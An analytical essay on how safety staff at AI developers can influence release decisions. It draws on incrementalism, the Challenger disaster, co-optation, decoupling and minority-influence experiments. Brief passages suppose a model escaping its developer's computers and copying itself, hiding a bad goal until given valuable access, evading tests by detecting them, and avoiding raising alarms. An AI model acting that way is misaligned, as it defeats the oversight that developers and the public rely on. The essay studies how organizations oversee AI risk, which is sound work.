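*Beware unfinished bridges*, a post on an online forum, uses bicycle lanes to illustrate thresholds. Some people will cycle in traffic and some will use an unprotected lane, but a large group wants to cycle and will ride only in a protected lane. If a city only paints a line on the road, none of that group will ride. The city might then conclude that they don't want to cycle, when in fact they needed a protected lane.

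Dangerous abilities in AI could have thresholds too. Suppose a model needs ten skills to escape from its developer's computers and copy itself elsewhere. A model with nine of them does no harm, but the developer can learn little from its good record about whether the next model will be safe. Harm could also be delayed if a model learned a bad goal in training but acted on it only after someone gave it access to something valuable.

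Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, applied similar reasoning to toxic chemicals and nuclear power. Both had worked for Lindblom and accepted that people learn to handle complex problems by trial and error, but they gave four reasons why environmental dangers make this difficult. A single mistake can affect billions of people, and its effects may be irreversible. Evidence of harm can be slow to arrive, and for the pesticide DDT it took about 25 years. There may also be too many hazards to watch, with more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use in the United States at the time.

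The worst AI risks could share the first two features, scale and irreversibility. It is less clear that they would share the third, delay, because millions of people may use a new model within days and report what goes wrong. Lindblom's method works very well for some AI harms. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will complain, and the developer can add a confirmation step and see whether the complaints stop.

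Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, treated the usefulness of incrementalism as a matter of degree and proposed four conditions that reduce it. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether incrementalism works for AI in general. Lustick extended the argument to decentralization, which had also been recommended for coping with complex problems. This is relevant to developers where separate teams handle security, testing and monitoring, because each team can improve its own part while nobody checks whether the parts work together.

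### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these conditions. Suppose that a developer will eventually release a model powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that with today's safeguards the chance of it doing so is 10 percent. Safety staff get one new measure adopted every quarter, and each measure removes 5 percent of the remaining risk. The first reduces the risk from 10 percent to 9.5 percent, the second to about 9 percent, and after *n* measures the risk is 10% × 0.95ⁿ.

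Suppose instead that the measures depend on each other, so that none of them helps until 12 are in place. From then on, they have the same combined effect as in the previous case.

| Model arrives after | Measures in place | Risk if each measure helps by itself | Risk if nothing helps until 12 are in place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 4 | 8.1% | 10% |
| 2 years | 8 | 6.6% | 10% |
| 3 years | 12 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
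| 5 years | 20 | 3.6% | 3.6% |

If each measure helps by itself, even one year of small wins reduces the risk by 1.9 percentage points, to 8.1 percent. The remaining risk is still appalling, but if the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the reduction would save about 150 million lives on average.

If the measures only work together, the staff could meet every target in the first year and celebrate four wins without reducing the risk. If they have five years, the risk is the same whether the measures work separately or only together. Staff who don't know how long they have must allow for both timelines. If the model is equally likely to arrive after one year or five, the average risk is 5.9 percent when each measure helps by itself and 6.8 percent when the measures only work together.

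Safety measures might depend on each other. A test for dangerous abilities prevents nothing if no rule specifies which result should stop a release. The rule is no use if nobody has the authority to enforce it. Both may fail if someone can steal the model before the test is finished.

The table also depends on an assumption that favors the strategy, that the first 12 wins are the right 12. In Weick's account, people take small wins wherever they find an opportunity. Suppose that staff could win any of 24 measures, but only one particular set of 12 would work. If they picked at random, the chance of getting those 12 first would be about one in 2.7 million. Real staff would choose much better, but they would need a plan and would sometimes have to pass up an easy win for a harder one.

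Measures can also overlap. The calculation assumes that each new measure catches 5 percent of what the others missed. If a model can detect testing, a single trick might defeat five different tests, and the fifth would add almost nothing.

Finally, a win might speed up the development of dangerous models. Better safeguards can reassure customers and regulators, and methods that make a model follow instructions also make it easier to sell. Suppose that researchers outside the company also remove 5 percent of the remaining risk each quarter, and that the model would arrive in five years without the staff's measures. The outside researchers alone would reduce the risk to 3.6 percent by then. Now suppose that the staff add a measure every quarter, but these measures help the company so much that the model arrives in two years. Each group then has time for only eight measures, and the risk is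 4.4 percent, which is higher than it would have been without the staff's measures.

Under these assumptions, the staff do good only if the model still takes more than two and a half years to arrive. If it takes exactly that long, ten measures from each group give the same 3.6 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a researcher can at least ask whether each proposed measure would make the next model arrive sooner.

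### Wins that prepare for a crisis

Some wins reduce risk immediately. For example, a model's weights become harder to steal as soon as a developer gives fewer employees access to them. Other wins help only when something goes wrong, but they may be more valuable. They matter most if there turns out to be little time.

If staff have an evaluation they can run in a few hours, they can check after an alarming event whether other models behave the same way. With an incident reporting system, an engineer who notices something odd has someone to tell, and that person can see whether other teams have noticed it too. Someone with clear authority to stop a release can do so on a Saturday night without first persuading a group of executives.

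Weick thought that high arousal can improve performance if people have already decided what to do and practiced it thoroughly. A safety team that has rehearsed shutting down an AI agent should therefore cope better in an emergency than one that has to invent the procedure. The rehearsal is also a small win that most managers would allow.

*Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, an overview of Lindblom's ideas, notes later research suggesting that crises or widespread public alarm can also lead to major policy changes. People with a detailed proposal ready at such a moment have an advantage. Ruckelshaus could sue on his agency's first day because a suitable law had existed for about 80 years, though it had done little for anyone until he looked it up.

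Preparation also helps with an old problem in controlling technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes a tension between knowing enough about a technology's risks and still being able to control them. Before a model exists, a company can easily change its plans but has little evidence that it should. By the time the evidence is strong, customers may depend on the model. An early agreement that a particular test result will stop a release lets staff use their influence before that evidence exists.

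History gives some support for combining caution with learning. Morone and Woodhouse began their research believing that the United States had regulated risky technologies badly, and were surprised by how sensible they found the regulation. Regulators tried to limit the damage from accidents they couldn't foresee, sometimes assumed the worst, and tested substances instead of waiting for people to fall ill. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant exposed errors in design, maintenance, management and operation. Yet the average radiation dose it gave people living within 50 miles was less than 1 percent of what they get from natural sources in a year.

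Morone and Woodhouse recognized that luck might explain part of this record and that some harm might not have appeared yet. Public regulators also backed the protections they studied. A developer's employees can propose similar measures but can't fine their own company for ignoring them.

Managers may agree to crisis measures easily because the measures have no effect until someone uses them. A chief executive can give a safety team the power to stop a release and then overrule the team the first time it uses that power. This makes such a win hard to evaluate before a crisis.

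### Whether smaller warnings will come first

Trial and error is more useful if smaller accidents precede a catastrophe, and the events of 2026 give some reason to expect that they will. The incidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to take steps to pause training that summer were serious enough to get the companies' attention but left them able to respond.

This is only moderate evidence about the worst case. A model capable enough to cause a catastrophe might also be capable enough to avoid alarming anyone beforehand. The incidents developers see would then come mostly from less capable models, or from models that had no reason to hide what they were doing.

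To reduce risk, a warning also has to change a decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of AI catastrophes would come with a clear warning, that managers would heed 60 percent of the warnings, and that their response would work 80 percent of the time. Warnings would then prevent 24 percent of catastrophes and reduce a 10 percent risk to 7.6 percent, a slightly larger reduction than a year of small wins achieves in the table. If managers heeded only 20 percent of the warnings, the risk would fall only to 9.2 percent. Better detection couldn't make up for that, because even if every catastrophe came with a warning, the risk would be 8.4 percent.

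OpenAI was training a more powerful model by the end of August, so the summer's warnings did not produce a lasting halt. The company may first have fixed what it needed to fix. But when incidents end without serious harm, managers can also draw the bad lesson that such incidents are a normal part of building AI. People had raised concerns before the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A researcher who brings the next warning may find that her managers have heard several like it and seen the company survive.

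## How organizations absorb and silence their critics

An organization can neutralize a warning without punishing anyone for giving it. NASA's managers heard warnings about the space shuttle's booster rockets for years, while the shuttle came back safely from 24 flights. On January 28, 1986, hot gas leaked past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of Challenger's boosters. The shuttle broke apart and all seven people aboard died.

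### Getting used to the danger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records of the Challenger accident for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that people had gradually come to treat departures from their own safety standards as normal, which she called the normalization of deviance.

Vaughan described a cycle that NASA repeated. Engineers noticed a sign of danger in the joint, and NASA officially acknowledged it. The engineers then reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. At the next sign, they compared the damage with what they had last accepted, so the standard moved a little each time. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, one repair added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and NASA came to see the problem as acceptable because the repairs seemed to work. Engineers warned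 about the cold before Challenger's last flight but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

A standard can move a long way like this. Suppose an AI developer measures how often its models take unauthorized actions in tests, and will release any model with a rate at most 20 percent higher than that of the last release. Nobody approves a large increase, but after ten models the rate could be six times what it was at the start. A company that releases a model every two months would reach that point in less than two years.

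Vaughan concluded that nobody broke a rule or knowingly took such a serious risk with the crew's lives, according to Psych Safety's summary of her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The magazine Astronomy also reports that NASA's staff followed every procedure. The accident had usually been explained as a knowing gamble by managers under pressure.

An honest engineer can expose managers who knowingly hide a danger, but has nothing to expose when everyone sincerely believes the danger is acceptable. Times Higher Education quotes Vaughan's finding that this belief took hold among the managers and engineers who worked most closely on the space shuttle's boosters. Safety staff at an AI developer are in the equivalent position, so they may be among the first to get used to a worrying test result.

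Vaughan's explanation would be weaker if memos showed that managers privately thought the risk was much higher than they admitted. A looser threshold doesn't prove normalization, because Lindblom's trial and error requires people to change their rules when they learn something. A team might have found that a dangerous ability is harder to use than it feared, which is a good reason to relax a limit and a much better one than the fact that nothing went wrong last time.

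The best-known changes to AI developers' safety rules fit the theory poorly because they were large, deliberate and public. OpenAI added an exception for matching a competitor's release, and Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause. Normalization would be easier to find in small, unannounced decisions, such as how many failed runs a team will accept before it calls a test passed.

### Giving the critic a part to play

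James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States went deeper into the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) tried to explain why so many able people with doubts about the war had so little effect. He attributed this partly to what he called the domestication of dissenters.

Thomson's main example was George Ball, an undersecretary of state. When Ball began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Ball presumably felt good because he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues, who felt good because they had heard the case against escalation, escalated anyway. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Thomson admitted that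 he had enjoyed it when his own White House boss called him his "favorite dove."

Hirschman took up Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He thought the official dissenter loses power because everyone can predict what he will say and discount it in advance. By agreeing to be a member of the team, the dissenter also gives up his best weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

A safety researcher could become a predictable critic by asking for two more weeks before every release. If she objected to the last six models, managers learn nothing about the seventh when she objects again. They may allow ten minutes on the agenda for her objection. She would be more persuasive if she sometimes said that a model was ready. Anthropic tolerates senior staff who say publicly that AI may kill everyone. This freedom is real, but its significance is ambiguous for the same reason, since their managers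 already know what they think.

Thomson also described the effectiveness trap, in which people stay silent now so that others will listen to them later. By his account, the most ominous whisper about an official was "I'm afraid Charlie's beginning to lose his effectiveness." Officials therefore gave way on one issue to be heard on the next, where they had the same reason to give way. The woman who put off asking for child care reasoned the same way, but here doubters throughout the government were doing so at once.

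Some of the silent officials were rich, famous and sure of their place in history, and Thomson thought they feared losing their connection with power. If he was right, wealth may do less than one would expect to free Anthropic's employees to speak up. Someone with $10 million doesn't need the salary, but her money couldn't get her back into the meetings if she were shut out.

The doubters still had plenty of work, much of it in public relations. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his time on it because his own doubts made him good at calming other doubters. He answered letters from critics and met delegations of outraged Quakers. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title.

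Meanwhile, the dissenters' views were missing from the options presented to the president. In the summer of 1964, Johnson asked his advisers for as wide a range of options as possible. According to Thomson, they agreed on bombing North Vietnam and presented it alongside two phony alternatives that amounted to blowing up the world or running away. An AI company's chief executive has a similarly limited choice if the only options are releasing a model on Tuesday and abandoning it.

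Thomson was explaining his own conduct as well as other people's, and he couldn't know what would have happened without the doubters. He conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Clark Clifford is a partial counterexample. He argued privately against escalation in 1965, then supported the war. He became defense secretary in March 1968 and pressed for de-escalation, and Johnson cut back the bombing at the end of the month. Clifford's standing as a loyal supporter probably helped, but so did a major enemy offensive and a collapse in public support.

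Hirschman noticed that insiders find it harder to leave as an organization becomes more dangerous, because having somebody sensible inside seems more important. He grudgingly accepted that this reasoning is sometimes right. If a government could cause an ultimate disaster, it helps to have enlightened officials in place when the crisis comes, even if they kept their posts by being rather spineless. This is a good argument for a quiet safety researcher to stay at a frontier developer. But it only works if she would speak up in the crisis, and years of keeping quiet may have made that harder.

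### Adopting the rules without changing the work

A company can also accept its critics' demands and carry on much as before. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained why this gap between policy and practice, known as decoupling, is so common.

In their account, society comes to see certain departments and procedures as marks of a responsible organization. Organizations adopt these, whether or not they work, because courts, investors and employees expect it. For example, a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if it never enforces them.

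The rules then get in the way of the work. Enforcing them strictly would be inefficient, but the organization would lose support if it dropped them, so managers keep the rules and stop checking closely what people do. They delegate the work to professionals, state vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. People inside and outside the organization assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and inspecting the work would imply doubt about that.

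The safety report that a developer publishes with a new model could become a ceremony of this kind. The developer might describe hundreds of tests without saying which result would have stopped the release. If something went wrong, it could still cite the report in its defense. Meyer and Rowan observed that managers whose plans have failed can point to their economists' analyses, which perhaps nobody read, as proof that they were prudent.

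Decoupling should be rarer where outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrasted cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, whose education is much harder to discredit. An AI model resembles both, because customers find out within days whether it writes good code but can't easily tell whether it would behave well with more power. So a company might be strict about its models' coding but ceremonial about their safety, even if everyone there is sincere.

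Meyer and Rowan left others to test their theory. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. In firms without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice could be intentional or could emerge without a plan. Finding such a gap at an AI developer would therefore not show that anyone had planned it.

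*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that researchers had overlooked a gap between means and ends, which is more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. For example, an organization may run a safety course that doesn't reduce accidents. This gap can persist where nobody can see clearly how an activity leads to a result. As an organization tries harder to monitor itself, its structure becomes more complex, it constantly reforms itself, and it often diverts resources from its main goals.

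Anthropic's safety policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, which might be a sign of perpetual reform or, equally, of a company learning quickly. An observer could ask whether each revision followed from new evidence about the models, and whether anyone can name something the previous version prevented.

*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012), a study of American nonprofits, distinguished adopting a practice for show from implementing it for show. An AI developer that implemented safety testing for show would run every test and release the model whatever the results. The best evidence that a developer does neither would be a test that delayed a profitable model. Willingness to be inspected is also evidence, since Meyer and Rowan expected ceremonial organizations to avoid inspection. Anthropic's decision to let its trust request outside review of the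 company's risk reports is modest evidence in its favor. It would be stronger evidence if the trust obtained a critical review and the company acted on it.

### Bringing critics into the organization

Philip Selznick gave the classic account of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He used the term for bringing anyone, critic or not, into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to the organization. The book studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor region of the South. The agency's leaders promised to work through local institutions.

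Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. An organization uses the formal kind when it needs to look legitimate or reach the public. It creates committees or associations and gives people visible positions in them. The Tennessee Valley Authority did this with local farmers' associations that helped run its fertilizer program. The farmers took on responsibility for the program but got little power over it.

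Organizations use informal co-optation with groups that could do them serious damage. They give these groups a share in decisions, usually without saying so, because admitting it would undermine their claim to serve everyone. At the TVA, these groups were the state agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, which mostly represented better-off farmers. The TVA let the colleges run its farm program, and the colleges defended it against its political enemies. In exchange, the TVA gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. It also sided with the colleges against the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that helped poor farmers.

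Safety staff on an advisory committee can easily end up like the farmers in the associations. If they only make recommendations and executives decide, they share the blame for a bad release without having had the power to stop it. One way to judge the committee's power is to check whether it has ever prevented something executives wanted to do.

The TVA's history supports other interpretations. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis, emphasizes the conflicts of the New Deal and "ruthless domination." The colleges may have gained influence by winning a fight, in which case "co-optation" is too mild a term. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* tested part of Selznick's argument on five years of performance data from 500 organizations. It found support for the idea that outside partners can bias an organization toward clients who are already better off. This finding concerns strong partners, so it doesn't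 show whether giving weak critics a seat keeps them quiet.

### When the critics change the organization

The colleges that the TVA brought in got much of what they wanted, though people often cite the TVA as a warning to critics. *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* (Holdo and Bengtsson) defines co-optation more narrowly, as getting contenders to work with you without giving them any new advantages. By that definition, the TVA co-opted the farmers in its associations but not the colleges.

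The colleges had staff in every county and friends in Congress, and kept both after they began working with the TVA. This suggests that safety staff will influence a company roughly in proportion to what they could do without it. A researcher has some independent power if competitors want to hire her and her colleagues would leave with her, but much less if she depends on the company for her income, friends and access to models.

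Selznick's account is only partly encouraging, because critics are seldom the strongest group an organization absorbs. An AI developer also has to satisfy its investors, its largest customers and the government. If it changes to suit whichever group could hurt it most, it may change in the way its customers want rather than the way its safety team wants.

Weaker critics can still make progress. Meyer and Rowan thought that publicly displaying commitment leads people to try to make things work behind the scenes, and that this might serve an organization better in the long run than close control. A developer that hired a safety team mainly to please regulators would still employ several people who notice when a test is missing and can quote a published promise.

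Selznick did not think all co-optation was fatal. In a talk for his book's fiftieth anniversary, reprinted in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015), he warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organization's positive goals, which presumably means that an organization can survive compromising a few.

### Signs of co-optation

The table lists signs of co-optation that an observer with good access could look for, and evidence that would count against it. Drifting standards and ceremonial tests can neutralize critics even if nobody has tried to co-opt them, so the table includes those too.

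| Mechanism | Sign | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal co-optation | Safety staff sit on committees that only recommend | Executives dropped a plan they wanted because the committee objected |
| Informal co-optation | Policy moves toward a powerful partner after private talks | The company refused that partner something important |
| Domestication | Everyone knows who will object and what they will say | The same person sometimes approves a release, and plans change when she doesn't |
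| Domestication | The critics' proposal is missing from the options that reach the chief executive | The chief executive has seen it in the critics' own words |
| Effectiveness trap | Staff keep postponing an objection to protect their standing | They later risked that standing on a more important issue |
| Decoupling | Reports count the tests completed and name no result that would stop a release | A bad result delayed a profitable model |
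| Means–ends decoupling | Procedures multiply, but nobody can say what they prevent | Outsiders checked that a procedure catches the failures it is meant to catch |
| Normalization of deviance | Staff compare each model with the last one they accepted | They compare it with a limit set before testing, and have sometimes tightened the limit |

Most of these signs also appear in organizations that listen to their critics, so a single sign is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an influential safety team wins 30 percent of its disputes with executives and a co-opted one wins 2 percent. Three defeats in a row are only 2.7 times as likely for the co-opted team. Ten in a row are 29 times as likely, which is strong evidence, but a team may need years to have ten serious disputes.

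Counting defeats also fails to detect the effectiveness trap, because a team that objects only when it expects to win can have an excellent record of winning disputes and no influence on the decisions that frighten it most. Its members could check for this by privately writing down what they think of each release before deciding whether to say it.

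## Experiments on minority influence and speaking up

Experiments can test what happens when someone speaks up, because the researcher decides who dissents and when, and compares the result with groups where nobody did. A safety team can learn from private notes how often its members stay silent, but not what would have happened if they had spoken. Most participants in the experiments have been strangers answering questions that hardly mattered to them.

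### Calling a blue slide green

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) tested whether two people could sway four. They showed blue slides to groups of six and asked everyone to name the color aloud. Two members of each group were secretly working for the researchers as confederates and called the slides green. According to the study notes site tutor2u, the sample was 172 women, and each group saw 36 slides.

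When the confederates said green every time, the other participants said green in 8.42 percent of their answers, or about three slides out of 36. When the confederates said green two thirds of the time, the figure was 1.25 percent, and in a control group without confederates it was 0.25 percent. The handbook chapter *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) gives these figures. Moscovici concluded that a minority gets its influence from being consistent.

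The effect was real but small. In a 1976 follow-up, a consistent minority of two got participants to answer "green" about 10 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a unanimous majority of four and 12 percent for an inconsistent majority. A majority seems to lose much of its influence when its members are inconsistent.

A minority can vary its answers and still be consistent. In a 1974 experiment, some confederates gave one answer for bright slides and another for dim ones, such as "green" and "green-blue". Participants gave more green answers in response to them than to confederates who said green every time, apparently because they could see a rule behind the varied answers. A safety researcher could likewise apply one stated test to every model, which would also keep her from becoming the predictable dissenter Hirschman described.

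A minority's tone also affects its influence. Gabriel Mugny gave people texts from minority groups on subjects such as ecology. Some groups declared themselves "absolutely" in favor of an extreme position, and others "rather" in favor of some of it. Readers thought both equally consistent but generally agreed more openly with the milder groups. In a few other experiments, a minority that seemed dogmatic pushed people away from its position.

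### What people admit and what they absorb

Wendy Wood and colleagues (1994), in *Minority Influence*, combined the results of 97 experiments and found that minorities had more influence when people saw them as especially consistent. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*, reported that people who heard from a minority agreed with it to a small or moderate degree, whether they answered privately or in front of the minority.

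Minorities had a larger effect on indirect questions, where people didn't notice the connection to the minority's argument, than on direct ones. For example, if a minority argued that corporations are mainly responsible for pollution, researchers might ask whether individuals are. Majorities were more persuasive than minorities on direct questions but not on indirect ones.

Wood and colleagues think people don't want to side with deviants, even privately. This reluctance appeared when the minority was an unusual social group, such as a feminist organization, but not when researchers described the minority only by its size, such as 18 percent of the population. In one of the 1996 experiments, people who wanted to distance themselves from a group moved away from their own opinion after learning that the group shared it.

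An engineer might therefore reject an argument from "the safety people" and accept the same argument from a fifth of his own team. He might also vote against delaying a release, then write a stricter test for his next project without connecting the two. The researcher would have influenced him, but it might be too late for the model that worried the researcher.

Minorities can lose even their indirect influence. In one version of a line-judging task, Mugny first told participants that the task involved optical illusions. The minority then had no direct or indirect influence, probably because participants already had an explanation for why it was wrong. Colleagues who think a safety test is unreliable also have a ready reason to dismiss an alarming result, so a researcher may need to settle arguments about the test before she has such a result to report.

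### Dissent that makes people look harder

Moscovici believed that a minority could change how people see. After looking at a blue slide, people briefly see a yellow-orange afterimage, and after a green slide they see a red-purple one. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported that a confederate who called blue slides green shifted people's afterimages toward red-purple, but only if participants thought she belonged to a minority.

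Later researchers undermined this result. One team found the same shift when the confederate represented a majority, and another found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin pointed out that the original slide contained a lot of green. With a pure blue slide, the afterimages shifted the other way. According to Butera and colleagues, the replications suggest that hearing a strange answer simply made people look at the slide more carefully.

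Prompting colleagues to find answers of their own may be more useful to safety staff than converting them. In a 1983 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler asked groups of six to find a simple figure hidden in more complicated drawings. Confederates pointed out one easy case and one difficult one. When the confederates were a majority of four, participants tended to copy them. When they were a minority of two, participants found more hidden figures that the confederates had not pointed out. This happened even when the confederates were wrong about the difficult case, and participants did not give more wrong answers of their own.

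A researcher who objects to a release for a mistaken reason could thus still lead her colleagues to a real flaw, if she objects while they have time to look for it.

### Saving up credit before dissenting

Many safety staff plan to build credibility now and use it when it matters. The psychologist Edwin Hollander provided a theory for this plan in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958). He defined idiosyncrasy credit as the accumulated good impressions that let a member depart from a group's expectations before the others punish them. Members gain credit by being good at the group's work, and status from outside the group can add to it. Recent odd behavior uses it up, and a person whose credit reaches zero is no longer regarded by the group as a member. A respected member also loses less credit than a marginal one for the same offense.

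Hollander's theory implies that a dissenter should conform first. Moscovici's results seem to favor objecting from the start and never wavering.

Hollander tested his idea in 1960 by placing a confederate in small groups of students who were solving problems. The confederate was usually right, but he broke the group's procedures at different stages. The students followed his advice more readily if he had kept to the procedures before breaking them. This is the closest experimental test of the plan to save up credibility, and the result supports it.

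The experiment is still far from the situation of safety staff. The students soon learned that the confederate was usually right, whereas a researcher who warns of a catastrophe may never get such proof. He also broke rules about how to work together but never opposed what the group was trying to do. Most importantly, he followed a script that told him when to start dissenting, whereas a real employee can keep putting it off until after the next promotion. The experiment therefore shows how credit can give a dissenter influence, but not whether people who build up credit will ever use it to dissent.

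High standing doesn't always protect people who break norms. In *Status, Expectations and Sanctions for Deviance*, Wahrman tried to explain why high-status members sometimes receive little punishment for doing so and sometimes receive harsher penalties than anyone else. If a respected head of safety opposes a launch, executives might listen when they wouldn't listen to a junior colleague, or they might feel especially betrayed.

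Evidence from real workplaces is less encouraging. Researchers expected employees with strong relationships with their managers to raise more objections and risks, and the managers to be more receptive. "Neither was true," one of them says in the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows*. Many people would try to build a good relationship first, though it isn't quite the same as idiosyncrasy credit.

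Some invented numbers show how much the plan depends on timing. Suppose a researcher who objects to a dangerous model today has a 10 percent chance of stopping it, and two years of saving credit would raise this to 30 percent. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that the model arrives before she is ready to speak, and that if it arrives later, there is a 60 percent chance that she is still willing to object. If she waits, her chance of stopping it is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9 percent, slightly lower than the 10 percent she would have had if she had been willing to speak all along.

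### How managers rate people who challenge them

Speaking up can also lower an employee's performance rating. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared challenging voice, which tries to change an accepted policy or practice, with supportive voice, which defends one. Burris's field study covered 281 restaurants and used data from store managers and their supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. He also ran two experiments.

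Managers rated people who challenged them as worse performers than people who supported existing practice, and were less likely to endorse the challengers' ideas. How loyal and how threatening the speaker seemed helped to explain both results. The restaurant results alone might have arisen because weaker employees complain more or have worse ideas, but the experiments make that explanation less likely.

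Leaders of AI developers often say they want to be challenged, which restaurant managers don't usually do. Safety staff can also quote their employer's published promises. A researcher who says "we should run the test our policy requires" is defending an existing policy, which is supportive voice by Burris's definition, even if it delays a launch. Burris didn't test whether managers see it that way when the policy is inconvenient. If the company rewrites the policy, asking for the old test becomes a challenge.

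### How many people it takes

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large a committed minority has to be to change what everyone else does. They put 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

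In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21 percent of the total, and on average only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and most people switched. In one pair of groups, one more confederate was enough to change the outcome.

The sudden change makes sense if people choose the name that most of their recent partners used. Suppose they remember the last 12. If 15 percent of partners use the new name, the chance that at least seven of those 12 used it is less than 0.1 percent. If 25 percent use it, the chance is about 1.4 percent, roughly 20 times as high. Each person who switches then makes others more likely to switch.

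Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure. People in the experiment had no reason to prefer the old name except that others used it. Executives have many reasons to release a model on time, and they don't decide by copying the last colleague they met. The result is more relevant to habits that spread between colleagues, such as John Ziwak's working hours. In a team of 20, five people who always list the dangers their tests could have missed might be enough to make such lists standard.

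The confederates also never wavered, though real people do. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment without confederates. The researchers put 456 students at a Chinese university into 16 networks of about 28 and asked for their opinions on subjects such as the cause of the US-China trade war. Each student saw five others' opinions and could revise their own, three times in all. The researchers treated the seven students in each network with the most distinctive shared view as the minority, again 25 percent.

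When the dissenters saw the opinions of randomly chosen people, they drifted toward the majority and had almost no influence on it. In other networks, the researchers at first showed each dissenter the opinions of five people, three of whom were fellow dissenters. These dissenters kept more of their original views and moved the majority a little, though not enough to reverse the group's opinion. Barbara Waugh had reached a similar conclusion about Hewlett-Packard's scattered environmentalists.

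In some networks, however, everyone mostly saw people who already agreed with them. This helped the dissenters keep their views in later rounds, but their influence on the majority faded. Safety staff who socialize only with each other may also lose influence over their other colleagues.

### How radicals affect moderates

A radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's radicals bring to its moderates. If one group blockades a factory, a union that asks for a meeting may look reasonable by comparison, or the public may decide that all the factory's critics are dangerous.

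Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments. Participants read about an activist group with either moderate or radical goals and either moderate or radical tactics. They then read about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same.

| Movement | Participants | Support for the moderate group when the other group's tactics were moderate | Support when they were radical |
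|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Animal rights | 1,116 | 5.01 out of 7 | 5.25 out of 7 |
| Climate | 1,656 | 69.3 out of 100 | 73.2 out of 100 |

The radicals slightly increased support for the moderates in both experiments, by about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Radical goals alone made no reliable difference to support, so a group that peacefully demands an end to all AI development may not make a researcher who wants a two-week delay look more moderate.

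In the animal rights experiment, the radicals' tactics, which included dousing delivery trucks with blood, raised support for the moderates but lowered support for the radicals' own group by about four times as much. The tactics did not make participants more willing to eat less meat. Six experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business also found that extreme protests made people identify less with the protesters' causes.

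Dasch, Bellm and colleagues report two more experiments in *The Radical Flank*, one on catering at a British university (485 participants) and one on fracking in the United States (455). A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it only reduced support for the radicals.

AI safety also has a dispute between moderates and radicals, but these experiments measured public opinion, whereas insiders need to persuade executives. Simpson and colleagues also suggest that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convince people that the moderates and radicals are one group. If an employee has friends among the protesters outside her office, opponents might easily portray her as part of their group.

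### When people have more to lose

Participants in these experiments risked at most a little money and some embarrassment. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, in which confederates give obviously wrong answers about the length of a line, to test whether higher stakes matter. The 210 participants, each facing five confederates, gave wrong answers 33 percent of the time. When Franzen and Mader paid for correct answers, the figure fell to 25 percent. On political statements, which had no correct answer, 38 percent conformed.

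Money thus made people more independent, but only because it rewarded them for being right, which equity doesn't do. If a delay reduced an AI developer's share price by 1 percent, an employee with $10 million in shares who successfully argued for the delay would lose $100,000.

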